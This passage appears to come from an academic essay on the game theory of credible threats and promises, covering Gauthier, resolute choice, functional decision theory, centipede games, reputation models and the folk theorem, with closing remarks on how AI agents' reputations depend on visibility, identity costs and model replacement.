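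### Gauthier's case for keeping to the plan

The philosopher David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion from such cases in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). As MacIntosh sets out his reasoning in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), if an agent does best by intending something, the intention is rational, and if the intention is rational, so is acting on it. A supplier that was right to adopt the cutoff plan would then also be right to carry it out.

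Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) applies the idea to cooperation. A straightforward maximiser does whatever has the highest payoff at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps its side of a mutually beneficial arrangement as long as it expects the others to keep theirs. In the advance-payment game, if clients can tell the two apart, they pay only the constrained maximiser, so it earns 2 and the straightforward maximiser earns 0.

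Gauthier's critics agreed that such a disposition can be beneficial, but denied that this makes the resulting acts rational. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that an armed robber's threats against his children no longer influence him. Parfit holds that taking the drug is rational but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational, however useful it turns out to be. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), considered the two obvious ways out of Kavka's paradox, saying that it is wrong to form the intention or that it is right to fulfil it. He sided with Kavka against Gauthier, arguing that it may be right to form the intention and still wrong to act on it. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour objected that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if the threatener has committed itself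 in advance, so that it is certain to carry out the threat.

Gauthier later replied to this kind of criticism in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) with a story about two farmers, adapted from David Hume. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we both do better if we help each other harvest. I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped me, I would gain nothing from the work of helping you. You know this, so you don't help me, and we both harvest alone. Gauthier argues that if reasoning correctly about my aims leaves me worse off by my own standards, I have probably misunderstood what correct reasoning is.

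Gauthier rejects the reply that I do as well as a rational person can, and that someone with a different character just has better luck. Unlike a weak man who can't lift a heavy stone, I am able to help with your harvest. Only my view of my reasons stops me. He therefore proposes to judge ways of deliberating instead of single acts. A way of deliberating is rational if using it serves the agent's aim best, counting both the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible, such as a sincere promise. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it.

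On this view you should drink the toxin. Gauthier points out that you would happily spend the night strapped to a couch, with a time lock set to release the toxin into your mouth in the morning, if the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention. Simply deciding to drink would be better, because you could then sleep in your own bed.

The two sides disagree about whether acts have a standard of their own, as beliefs do. A false belief may make me happier, but that doesn't make it true or give me evidence for it. Gauthier's opponents hold that acts have a standard too, namely their consequences from the time of acting, so an irrational act can be part of a profitable disposition. Gauthier sees no reason to accept such a standard if it defeats the aim it is supposed to serve. His argument shows that the second premise has unwelcome consequences, but it doesn't quite show that the premise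 is false. Someone who accepts it can admit that rational people sometimes do worse, and advise them to use a commitment device.

### Why a failed threat differs from a promise

Even if Gauthier is right, an agent shouldn't stick to every plan it makes. If I promise to meet you tomorrow, forgetting that I have an important job interview, keeping the promise may be foolish. In 1994 Gauthier proposed a rule for such cases. When the time comes to act, the agent compares how well it will do by acting as announced with how well it would have done had it made no commitment. If acting as announced is at least as good, the agent should do so. Otherwise, the commitment was foolish, and the agent should do whatever is best from then on.

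Applied to the two running games, the rule treats promises and threats differently:

| Payoff to the player that made the announcement | Acts as announced | Goes back on it | Had made no announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Provider, after payment** | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Supplier, after a refusal** | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The provider gives up 2 by delivering but still ends up 2 better off than if it had made no promise. If the supplier cuts off the buyer, however, it does worse than if it had backed down or never made the threat. So under the rule, the provider should deliver and the supplier should continue.

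Gauthier admitted that this undercut his own earlier defence of deterrence, in which he had judged a threat from the point of view of the player about to make it. Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the buyer will give in. Committing itself to a cut-off is then worth 5 × 0.6 = 3 on average, compared with 2 for doing nothing. On the earlier view, if that estimate was reasonable, the supplier should follow through even when the buyer refuses. But by then the supplier has learned that the threat didn't work, and carrying it out would mean ignoring this. A provider that receives its payment learns no such thing, because its promise worked.

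Even for promises, the rule can leave both sides worse off, as another version of the harvest story shows. Suppose I get 5 if we each harvest alone. If we help each other, I get 8 if I am lucky, with probability 0.8, and 0 if I am not. That averages 6.4, so I would like to exchange help. But if I am unlucky, the rule releases me from my promise, because 0 is less than 5. You get 10 if I return your help, 0 if I don't and 9 if you never help me. You can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 from a promise that I will keep only if I am lucky. That is less than 9, so you refuse, and I get 5 and you get 9. If I were sure to keep my promise, I would average 6.4 and you would get 10.

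To deal with such risks, Gauthier allowed agents to adopt policies as well as single commitments. Suppose our supplier adopts a policy of threatening ten buyers, and nine give in. If it cuts off the tenth, it will have earned 45, compared with the 20 it would have earned without threats, at 2 per buyer. The rule therefore requires it to carry out the threat, even though backing down would bring its total to 47. This argument doesn't depend on reputation, so it holds even if the tenth buyer is the last one the supplier ever meets. But if cutting off the tenth buyer cost the supplier 30 in damages, its total would fall to 15, and the rule would no longer support the cut-off. Gauthier concludes that a rational agent can't sincerely make a threat so costly that carrying it out would wipe out everything the policy had gained.

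Policies make the difference between promises and threats less clear and the rule less convincing. Suppose two suppliers face the same refusal and the same future payoffs. The rule implies that one should cut off the service and the other should not, merely because the first has adopted a policy.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen arrived at a related view by studying how people carry out plans over time. His book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) compares different kinds of chooser. A myopic chooser picks the plan that looks best and abandons it when something better turns up. A sophisticated chooser foresees such changes and considers only plans that it will later want to carry out, as backward induction requires. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and sticks to it, because it gives weight to its earlier decision when it makes the later one.

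In the advance-payment game, a myopic provider intends to deliver but, once paid, keeps the money without delivering. If clients foresee this, they don't pay. A sophisticated provider knows that it wouldn't keep its promise, and would pay up to 2 for a commitment device that made clients willing to pay. A resolute provider delivers and earns 2 without spending anything on a device.

McClennen rejects separability. On his view, a provider that has received money because it adopted a plan is in a different position from one that just happens to be holding 4 of somebody else's money. This is plausible for the provider, which has come out ahead under the plan as a whole. It is less plausible for the supplier, because although a resolute supplier does well as long as buyers give in, after a refusal its resolve earns it 0, and its only justification is the money it had hoped to make.

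### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) object to the argument on different grounds in *Functional Decision Theory*. They accept that nobody can cause a past event to change, but they dispute what a player should hold fixed when it imagines acting differently.

Two calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If the sum had a different answer, both displays would change. A player's decision and an accurate prediction of it are linked in the same way, because the predictor works through the player's own reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Under their theory, a player should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and choose the output that would lead to the best result, given everything that depends on it, including other people's predictions.

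The difference from the standard view, causal decision theory, shows in the formulas. A causal decision theorist picks the action *a* that maximises

E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*),

where *V* is the value of the outcome, *x* is what the player has observed, and "do" means setting the action to *a* and changing only what the action causes. A functional decision theorist maximises

E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)),

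where FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the output of the player's own decision procedure, given its beliefs *P*, its map *G* of what depends on what, and its observations *x*. The procedure's output can affect an earlier prediction on this map, whereas in the first formula the action can't.

Their main example of a promise is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you dying in the desert and offers you a lift to the city if you will pay her $1,000 when you arrive. She can't enforce this, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left to die would cost you the equivalent of $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist wouldn't pay once in the city, because paying then gains it nothing. It therefore can't honestly say that it would pay, and it almost certainly stays in the desert. A functional decision theorist would pay. Assuming the driver misjudges honest promises as often as lies, the expected loss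 is $990,000 for someone who wouldn't pay and $10,990 for someone who would.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it would be rational to bind yourself to pay, it should also be rational to act as though you had. They give more weight to the fact that people who use their theory tend to end up richer. The usual objection is that such examples reward irrationality, and that one can always invent an example that does. For instance, a predictor might reward people who choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. They reply that the driver cares only about what you will do, not how you decide, and that you can do what she wants.

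The theory gives the same answer as Gauthier about the provider's promise but not necessarily about the failed threat. Suppose the buyer predicts the supplier with 99 percent accuracy and accepts whenever it expects a cut-off. The supplier earns 4.95 on average if its procedure outputs "cut off", because the buyer almost always gives in, and 2.03 if it outputs "continue". The new information that made Gauthier change his mind doesn't change this calculation, so even after a refusal the supplier should cut off the service, in the one case in a hundred where the buyer has misjudged it.

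But this assumes the buyer only responds to its prediction. If the buyer also reasons by functional decision theory, it may ask whether the supplier would threaten a buyer known to refuse. Then each side's policy depends on a prediction of the other's, and the answer depends on the map *G*. Yudkowsky and Soares say constructing such a map is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

They also claim that their agents resist extortion. In one of their examples, an honest predictor may send a letter to a homeowner who has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. The predictor sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay because paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, and a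 causal decision theorist refuses too. The predictor doesn't harm a homeowner who refuses, so the letter isn't a threat in the usual sense, and the example can't show how the theory would handle the cut-off game.

### What the other side has to know

If a player judges each act separately, the other side needs to know only the payoffs and that the player will act on them. The rival views require more. Constrained maximisation and resolute choice benefit a player only if others can recognise the player's disposition, at least some of the time. Gauthier's farmer, for example, has to be a poor deceiver whose neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. Functional decision theory requires others to make predictions that depend on how the player actually decides.

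Suppose the other side reads the player's disposition correctly with probability *a*, whichever disposition the player has, and acts on what it reads. In the advance-payment game, a provider disposed to deliver is paid with probability *a* and earns 2*a* on average, while one disposed to keep the money is paid only when misread and earns 4(1 − *a*). Being disposed to deliver is better if *a* is above 2/3. In the cut-off game, a supplier disposed to cut off earns 5*a* on average, and one disposed to continue earns 5(1 − *a*) + 2*a*, so being disposed to cut off is better if *a* is above 5/8.

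| Accuracy | Provider delivers | Provider keeps the money | Supplier cuts off | Supplier continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 3.50 | 2.90 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 2.60 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.04 | 4.95 | 2.03 |

(If both dispositions are equally common, the client and the buyer do well to rely on readings this accurate.)

Those accuracies are not far-fetched for people. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces the billionaire's perfect scanner with a fallible lie detector and cites estimates that current methods classify both true and false statements correctly about 70 to 80 percent of the time. At 70 percent, an honest disposition would leave our provider only slightly better off. His model doesn't resolve the puzzle, though. It identifies the best course of action, but he considers that action irrational, so a rational player can't use the advice.

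If the other side can't read the player at all, the rival views lose most of their advantage. A client that pays every provider, whatever it believes, gives a functional decision theorist no reason to deliver. Under Gauthier's rule, a provider is also free not to deliver if it discovers that its client would have paid without any promise, because it could have kept the full 4 without promising. A program whose code the other side can read and run before moving is at the other extreme.

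### Changing the payoffs or overriding them

A player might carry out a costly threat because it wants to, or even though it would rather not. Suppose a supplier feels insulted by a refusal and gets satisfaction worth 3 from punishing it. Its payoff from cutting off is then 3 instead of 0, more than the 2 it gets by continuing, so its threat is credible. Similarly, a provider can make a credible promise if guilt would lower its payoff from cheating by more than 2. In both cases, we can write the new payoffs into the tree and solve for subgame perfection as before.

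Kavka's nation would use this method if it changed its values so that it preferred to retaliate. Kavka notes that a defender can also hand the decision to someone eager to punish, or to a machine programmed to retaliate. He thinks of the altered future self as another such agent.

A resolute supplier is different because it still prefers 2 to 0 when it cuts off the service. Raising its payoff for cutting off would predict its choice correctly but misdescribe the supplier, which gets no satisfaction from doing so. Economists who define payoffs by what a player chooses would say that no player can act against its own payoffs, because choosing to cut off the service shows that the supplier preferred to. That definition makes the second premise true by convention, and we can no longer ask whether the supplier's resolve left it worse off.

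We can represent part of the resolute supplier's behavior the way we represent an automatic shutdown, by adding an earlier move that removes its option to continue. If the buyer sees this move, it gives in. If the buyer can't see the move, its answer can't depend on it, so resolve can't win the supplier any concessions and leaves it 2 worse off whenever the buyer refuses. But the new tree treats resolve as a commitment device. It assumes the supplier can't change its mind after a refusal, whereas Gauthier and McClennen described a player that could change its mind but has reason not to.

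## When do repetition and reputation make threats and promises credible?

So far, the supplier and the provider have each dealt with one partner, once. Firms usually deal with each other again, and they learn from what happens to others. A supplier might cut off one buyer so that the next takes its threats seriously, and a provider might deliver this month's job to get next month's payment. In theory, whether these incentives make threats and promises credible depends heavily on whether everyone knows which round will be the last.

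### A known last round

Suppose a client and a provider plan to play the advance-payment game ten times, one job a month. Each job would create a surplus of 5, so together they could gain 50. It seems the provider should deliver in the first month, because failing to would risk the nine later payments.

Backward induction instead implies that the client never pays. In the tenth month the provider has no later payments to protect, so it would keep the money without delivering, and the client therefore doesn't pay. Both know this in the ninth month. Delivering the ninth job can't bring the provider a tenth payment, so it would keep the ninth payment too, and again the client doesn't pay. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the two lose the whole 50. The result would be the same for a plan of a thousand months.

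(This depends on the single game having only one subgame-perfect outcome, as both of our games do. If the last round had two, the players could agree to finish on the one that a cheat likes less whenever someone had cheated, and that could deter cheating in earlier rounds.)

Selten described the same problem for threats in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in one town after another, a local firm decides whether to open a rival shop. In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, Rosenthal (1981) gives the chain store a payoff of 5 if the local firm stays out, 2 if the firm enters and the chain store tolerates it, and 0 if the chain store fights. The supplier in the cut-off game has the same payoffs, so we can replace the chain store with a supplier that faces 20 buyers in turn, each of which sees what happened to the earlier ones.

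The last buyer refuses the price rise because the supplier has no later buyers to deter and will continue the service. Since the 20th buyer will refuse whatever happens, cutting off the 19th would gain the supplier nothing. The 19th buyer knows this and refuses too. By backward induction, all 20 refuse, the supplier never cuts anyone off, and it earns 20 × 2 = 40.

A supplier that ignored this argument could do much better. Suppose it cuts off every buyer that refuses, except the last three. If the first 17 give in, it earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of the 17 refuse and lose their service, it earns 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, still more than 40.

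Selten accepted that the induction argument was valid, but he wrote that in the chain store's place he would try to deter the entrants anyway. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023) recount in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* that he had the impression most people shared this inclination. In his experience, people with mathematical training recognised the argument as valid but refused to act on it. He called the conflict a paradox and attributed it to the limits of human rationality.

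### The centipede game

If a client worries that the provider will keep its money without doing the work, it could pay in instalments. Suppose they split the job into four equal parts. For each part, the client pays 1 in advance and receives work worth 1.75, which costs the provider 0.5. Either side can walk away when its turn comes. If neither does, the totals are the same as before.

| How the exchange ends | Client | Provider |
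|---|---|---|
| Client never pays | 0 | 0 |
| Provider keeps the 1st instalment | −1 | 1 |
| Client stops after one part | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Provider keeps the 2nd instalment | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| Client stops after two parts | 1.5 | 1 |
| Provider keeps the 3rd instalment | 0.5 | 2 |
| Client stops after three parts | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Provider keeps the 4th instalment | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 2 |

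The client now risks 1 instead of 4, but backward induction still leads to no deal. The provider would keep the last instalment, because 2.5 is more than 2. The client would therefore stop after three parts, so the provider would keep the third instalment, and so on up the table until the client refuses to pay the first.

Rosenthal introduced games of this shape, now called centipede games because the game tree looks like a long body with many legs. Kaneko and Ishikawa define them by two conditions: at each turn, a player does better by stopping than by going on if the other player stops next, but it does better still if both go on and it stops at its own next turn. In their 100-move version, both players get 2 if the first one stops at once and 202 if nobody ever stops. The player with the last move can get 203 by stopping, and because of that one extra unit, backward induction leaves both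 players with 2.

Rosenthal thought the mistake was to treat the other player's later moves as certain. He asked people to imagine choosing between a sure sum and letting an anonymous but sensible stranger decide what they got. The stranger could choose either nothing for both of them or a million dollars for the respondent and one dollar for the stranger. Most respondents would have accepted a sure sum of less than a million, because they did not want to rely completely on someone else to take the dollar, even though taking it was plainly in the stranger's interest.

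In a long game, small doubts of this kind grow as we work backwards. Rosenthal supposed, for illustration, that a player picks the better of two actions with a probability of 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in payoff, up to a maximum of 1. At the last move of his centipede, stopping is better by 1, so the player stops with probability 0.9. The player who moves just before that gets 8 from stopping and expects 7.3 from going on, so stops with probability 0.78. One move earlier, the advantage of stopping is only about 0.35. Further back, going on becomes better, and its probability reaches 1 before we reach the first move. Rosenthal argued that such doubts would also let the chain store deter most of its rivals.

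His formula is arbitrary, as he more or less admitted, but the result depends only on players making more mistakes when less is at stake, and on everyone expecting this. That seems a fair description of people, and of any software that spends less effort on small decisions.

### Would perfectly rational players really stop at once?

Rosenthal's players make mistakes, but Robert Aumann studied players whose rationality is common knowledge. This means that everyone knows all the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Aumann proved that such players reach the backward-induction outcome in a game where they see all earlier moves.

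The theorem assumes that each player would act rationally at every point where it might have to move, even at points it knows play will never reach. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that for the centipede game it is enough to assume that players act rationally at the points they actually reach. In the instalment example, suppose that rationality is common knowledge and that the last point play could reach is the client's decision on the third instalment. The client must stop there, since play goes no further. The provider knows this when it decides whether to deliver the second part. It would get 1.5 by keeping the second instalment and only 1 by delivering, so it doesn't deliver, and play never reaches the third instalment, which contradicts the supposition. The same contradiction arises for every point except the first, so the client pays nothing.

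Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, accepts that such proofs are correct but objects that they leave out what matters. A rational client decides not to pay by considering what would happen if it did, and if it did, the provider should then doubt the client's rationality. If the provider puts the probability that the client will pay a second instalment above one half, it does better to deliver the first part and keep the second instalment than to keep the first. A client that expects this reaction has a good reason to pay.

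Aumann's theorem doesn't cover what players would do after such a surprise. Binmore replies that without knowing this, we can't tell whether avoiding the surprise is rational. He points to another Nash equilibrium of a three-move centipede, in which the first player stops for certain but the second would go on with probability 1/3. The first player is then indifferent between stopping and going on, so going on would be no mistake. Binmore sees no reason why common knowledge of rationality should exclude this equilibrium. Philip Reny has similar doubts about subgames that players can reach only by playing irrationally. In a centipede game, the first decision to go on destroys the common knowledge that the proof assumes.

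Aumann considers this objection unsound and adds that his proof for the centipede avoids the issue, because it uses only what happens before a point, not what would happen after it. Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "if". Robert Stalnaker proved, apparently against Aumann, that common knowledge of rationality at every point does not imply backward induction. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traced the difference to how the two interpret "if the player were to reach this point". We can imagine play arriving there while everyone's plans stay the same, or we can imagine the most similar situation in which play does arrive there, where the players may have other plans and beliefs. Halpern built a model in which both results hold.

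So the theorem is sound but gives little help to a buyer that has just watched the supplier cut off someone else. Common knowledge of the supplier's rationality and payoffs ruled out that action. To decide what kind of supplier would do this, the buyer needs some idea of what other kinds there are.

### How a one percent doubt restores the threat

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, put such a doubt into the game from the start. In their model, applied to the cut-off game, the supplier has a 1 percent chance of being tough, meaning that it always cuts off a buyer that refuses, perhaps because it would lose money at the old price. Otherwise it is an ordinary supplier with the usual payoffs. The supplier knows which it is, but the buyers don't.

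The last buyer is in the same position as a buyer in the single game, so it accepts only if it puts the chance that the supplier is tough at 0.6 or more.

With two buyers left, an ordinary supplier loses 2 by making a cut-off but gains 3 if the last buyer then takes it for a tough supplier and accepts. If ordinary suppliers always cut off, the last buyer would learn nothing from a cut-off and would refuse as before. If they never did, a cut-off would prove that the supplier was tough, so an ordinary supplier would gain by imitating one. In equilibrium, an ordinary supplier cuts off just often enough that the last buyer, after seeing a cut-off, puts the chance of a tough supplier at exactly 0.6 and is indifferent between accepting and refusing.

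Let *p* be the chance of a tough supplier before the buyer answers, and *Q* the total chance that a refusal leads to a cut-off. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a tough supplier after a cut-off is *p*/*Q*. Setting this equal to 0.6 gives *Q* = *p*/0.6. The second-to-last buyer accepts if *Q* is above 0.6, which means that *p* must be above 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Each additional buyer multiplies the threshold by another 0.6, so with *n* buyers left the next one accepts if

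*p* > 0.6ⁿ.

| Buyers left | Chance of a tough supplier needed for the next buyer to accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 7.8% |
| 9 | 1.008% |
| 10 | 0.605% |
| 20 | 0.004% |

With a chance of 1 percent, buyers accept as long as ten or more remain. (This agrees with the general result. Kreps and Wilson scale the payoffs so that an entrant gets 0 by staying out, *b* if the monopolist tolerates it and *b* − 1 if the monopolist fights, and their threshold is *b*ⁿ. Subtracting 2 from our buyer's payoffs and dividing by 5 gives 0, 0.6 and −0.4, so *b* is 0.6.)

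If the supplier faces 20 buyers, the first 11 therefore accept. The 12th refuses because it puts the total chance of a cut-off at 59.5 percent, just under the 60 percent that would make it accept. If an ordinary supplier then continues the service, it reveals that it is ordinary, and the remaining eight buyers refuse too. If it cuts the 12th buyer off, the 13th thinks the supplier is somewhat more likely to be tough and accepts with probability 2/3. An ordinary supplier earns 11 × 5 + 9 × 2 = 73 on average, compared with 40 if everyone knew its payoffs.

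An ordinary supplier would also carry out the threat early on. If the first buyer refused, the supplier would earn 40 in total by continuing to supply that buyer and 68 on average by cutting the buyer off, because the next ten buyers would then still accept. Its threat is therefore credible in the strict sense, even though it loses 2 on the cut-off itself. But by Kreps and Wilson's formula, a supplier impatient enough to value the next contract at less than 0.4 of the present one gives way at the first refusal.

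The doubt can be even weaker. Suppose every buyer knows that the supplier is ordinary, but isn't sure that the other buyers know it. The supplier may then cut off one buyer to impress the others, so each buyer has reason to fear being the one cut off. Kreps and Wilson report that Milgrom and Roberts (1982) worked out models of this kind, and others with a continuum of monopolist types. Selten's argument depends on the payoffs being common knowledge, which is hard to achieve between firms that keep their costs secret.

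These models give the same result whether the supplier meets 20 buyers once each or one buyer 20 times. The result changes if a lasting buyer may also be tough, meaning that it would rather lose the service than pay more, because both sides then have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson solve a version in which each side can give in at any moment. With the payoffs of the cut-off game, the side that seems less likely to be tough gives in at the start with some probability. If the supplier is tough with a probability of 2 percent and the buyer with 1 percent, an ordinary buyer gives in at once about half the time. Otherwise they fight, which hurts both, until one of them gives in. On average, an ordinary player does no better in the fight than if it had conceded immediately.

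Doubt can support promises as well. In the same year, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed that it can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. A similar calculation applies to a provider that serves a series of clients, each of which sees how it treated the earlier ones. The next client pays when the chance that the provider always delivers is above (4/7)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of clients left. If that chance is 1 percent, clients pay as long as nine or more remain, and an ordinary provider is sure to deliver as long as ten or more remain.

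These results are only as convincing as the reason for assuming a 1 percent chance that the supplier is tough. If the buyers instead suspected that the supplier might be unusually soft, all 20 would refuse, as in Selten's analysis. Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get almost any outcome by choosing the small uncertainty cleverly, and they noted that nothing in game theory helps with the choice. Their equilibrium is unique if a cut-off never makes buyers think the supplier *less* likely to be tough, a condition they call plausibility. Without it, there are stranger equilibria in which even a tough supplier gives way.

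### No known last round

The unravelling argument starts from the last round, so it doesn't apply if nobody knows which round that will be. Suppose that after each job the client will need another with probability *w*. The client pays in advance every time, but if the provider ever keeps the money without delivering, the client never pays again.

A provider that always delivers can expect

2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2/(1 − *w*).

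A system that keeps the money gets 4 now and nothing afterwards. Delivering is at least as good if 2/(1 − *w*) ≥ 4, which means *w* ≥ 1/2.

At *w* = 1/2 the relationship lasts only two jobs on average, yet that is enough to make the promise credible, whereas the promise would not be credible if both sides knew the relationship would last exactly a thousand jobs. The difference arises because the promise depends on the provider thinking, at each job, that there is a good enough chance of another. As a prediction about behaviour, the contrast is hard to believe, and Rosenthal doubted that firms would act very differently early in a long game merely because it had an end.

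A client can lower the threshold by paying more. If the price is *P*, the provider gets *P* once if it keeps the money without delivering, or *P* − 2 each time it delivers, so the condition becomes *w* ≥ 2/*P*. At a price of 5 instead of 4, a 40 percent chance of another job is enough, and the client still gains 2 on each job.

Threats can become credible in the same way. Suppose the supplier faces a series of buyers, with a chance *w* of another after each. Buyers accept the price rise as long as the supplier has cut off everyone who refused. If it ever continues after a refusal, all later buyers refuse. After a refusal, cutting the buyer off gives the supplier 0 now and 5 from each later buyer, while continuing gives it 2 now and 2 from each later buyer. Cutting off is at least as good if 5*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 2/(1 − *w*), so *w* must be at least 0.4.

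Repetition makes more outcomes possible, but it doesn't determine which one occurs. It is also an equilibrium for every buyer to refuse and the supplier always to continue, however likely another round is. Likewise, it is an equilibrium for the client never to pay and the provider never to deliver, even in a relationship that goes on forever.

The general result is the folk theorem. It uses each player's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player that responds as well as it can. In the cut-off game this is 2 for both sides, since the buyer can always accept and the supplier can always continue. In the advance-payment game it is 0 for both, since the client can refuse to pay and the provider cannot prevent this. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved the version for subgame-perfect equilibria. If the players care enough about the future, such an equilibrium can produce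 any average payoffs that the players can achieve together and that give each more than its minmax payoff. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that it be possible to reward and punish them separately.

For a patient supplier and buyer, the theorem allows every division between (2, 5), where the threat always works, and (5, 2), where it never does. For a patient client and provider, it allows full cooperation but also odder arrangements, such as a mutual understanding that the provider keeps every fourth payment. The client would then average 1.25 per job and the provider 2.5, and the client would accept this because the alternative is no deal. The theorem therefore shows what patient players could make credible, but predicting what they will do also requires knowing what they expect of each other.

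### Punishments have to be credible too

Like any other threat, a threat to punish a breach is credible only if carrying it out would be in the player's interest once the breach has happened. The client's threat to stop paying meets this condition. Once the client expects the provider to keep any further payment without delivering, not paying is its best response, and the provider has no reason to deliver to a client that won't pay again.

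The supplier's punishment is harder to make credible, because each cut-off costs it money. A threat to refuse service to a stubborn buyer in every future round isn't credible at any value of *w*, because the supplier would get 0 forever when it could get at least 2 in any round by relenting. The equilibrium in the previous section works because the cut-off lasts only one round, and later buyers pay 5 to a supplier that has punished but only 2 to one that has not. Proofs of the folk theorem also keep punishments short and make them worth carrying out, by rewarding players who punish or punishing those who don't.

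Even so, the parties may prefer to call off a punishment together. After a breach, the client and the provider face a future of (0, 0), while a fresh start would bring them (3, 2) per job. If the provider apologises and the client agrees to forget the matter, both are better off. But if the provider can count on forgiveness, it has no reason to deliver in the first place. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out this problem, because it only requires that neither player could gain by changing its own strategy alone.

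Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin studied this problem in 1989. They required that an equilibrium never lead to a situation that both sides would like to swap for another in the same equilibrium. The client's plan never to pay again fails this requirement. A plan that meets it must give the injured party a reason to insist on the punishment.

Suppose the provider can also do a job for free, which would give the client 7 and cost the provider 2. After a breach, the client refuses to pay until the provider has done one free job, and then normal trade resumes. The client gains from this punishment, so it has no reason to waive it. The provider accepts it if the future business is worth the cost, so that −2 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 0, which again gives *w* ≥ 1/2. The punishment also deters the breach under the same condition. A provider that keeps a payment gains 2 now but gets −2 instead of 2 in the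 next round, so it does not gain overall if 4*w* ≥ 2, or *w* ≥ 1/2. A one-round punishment that benefits the client therefore deters the provider at the same values of *w* as a punishment that lasts forever.

A threat like the supplier's is more vulnerable to renegotiation. If the supplier cuts off a buyer who refuses, both get nothing for that round, and almost any compromise would be better for both. The supplier resists compromise because of the effect on other buyers, so it would benefit from a secret one. AI agents that can exchange and settle proposals in seconds would have many chances to make such a deal.

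### What an AI agent needs in order to have a reputation

The calculations so far assume that the agent cares about later rounds, which can't be taken for granted with software. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, distinguishes agents that predict only the others' next move from agents that infer the others' whole strategy and compare plans for the future. Under certain assumptions, the short-sighted agents settle into equilibria of the game played once. In the advance-payment game, that means no payment and no delivery, however likely another job is. The far-sighted agents can sustain cooperation that depends on future payoffs, and Kang's simulations with a small language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, fitted this prediction. The proofs assume that every agent sees all past actions, but agents on the open internet often can't.

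The credibility of a promise depends on how likely future clients are to learn of a breach. Suppose they learn of it with probability *r*. Keeping the money still gains the provider 2, but it loses its future income of 2*w*/(1 − *w*) only with that probability, so delivery is rational if *w* ≥ 1/(1 + *r*). If clients always find out, this is the familiar 1/2. The chance of another job must be at least 2/3 if they find out half the time, and about 91 percent if they find out one time in ten. The supplier depends on visibility just as much, because cutting off one buyer can't deter the next if each buyer knows only how it was treated itself.

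A record is also worthless if its owner can escape it. An AI agent may be able to drop its name after a breach and return under another within minutes. If a new identity costs *c* and clients trust newcomers as much as established providers, a provider that keeps the money without delivering gains 2 now and pays *c* if there is another round. It therefore delivers only if *c* is at least 2/*w*. With a 90 percent chance of another job, a new identity would have to cost about 2.2, more than the provider earns from an honest job. Clients can impose such a cost by distrusting newcomers. If every new provider has to do its first job for free, starting again costs it 4, which is enough when *w* is at least 1/2. The drawback is that honest newcomers also have to do their first job for free.

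A reputation can attach to a name that passes from one agent to another. In a model from *Kreps (1990)*, each seller is active for only one period, but it can buy a name from its predecessor and sell it to its successor. Customers trust the name as long as no holder has abused it. An honest seller earns 1 and recovers the price of the name when it sells it, while a dishonest seller earns 2 but can't sell the name. Honesty is therefore more profitable if the name is worth more than 1. In the advance-payment game the gain from cheating is 2, so a provider that exists for only one job would still deliver if it held a name worth more than 2. Similarly, a firm that starts each AI agent for a single task and then shuts it down can carry the reputation from one agent to the next. This works only as long as someone will want the name later. If everyone knows when the service will close, the last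 holder can't sell the name, and the incentive to be honest unravels from the last period backward, as it did with ten jobs.

A firm can also change the model behind an agent while keeping the name, the account and the record. Whether this undermines the reputation depends on why clients trusted the agent. If they pay because the firm stands to lose future business, a new model makes little difference as long as it also serves the firm's long-term interest, because the firm's payoffs haven't changed. In Kreps and Wilson's model, however, buyers learn what kind of supplier they face from its past behaviour. If the firm may have replaced the AI model since the last cut-off, that cut-off may be evidence about a different supplier from the one buyers now face.

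When a firm announces that it has replaced the model behind an agent, clients can decide whether to treat the agent as a newcomer. If firms can replace models silently, clients that know this have to trust every agent's record a little less, including the records of agents that haven't changed. A firm can also exploit a good reputation by running a reliable model until its clients stop checking, then silently switching to one that keeps their money.

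## Do today's language models make credible threats and keep their promises?

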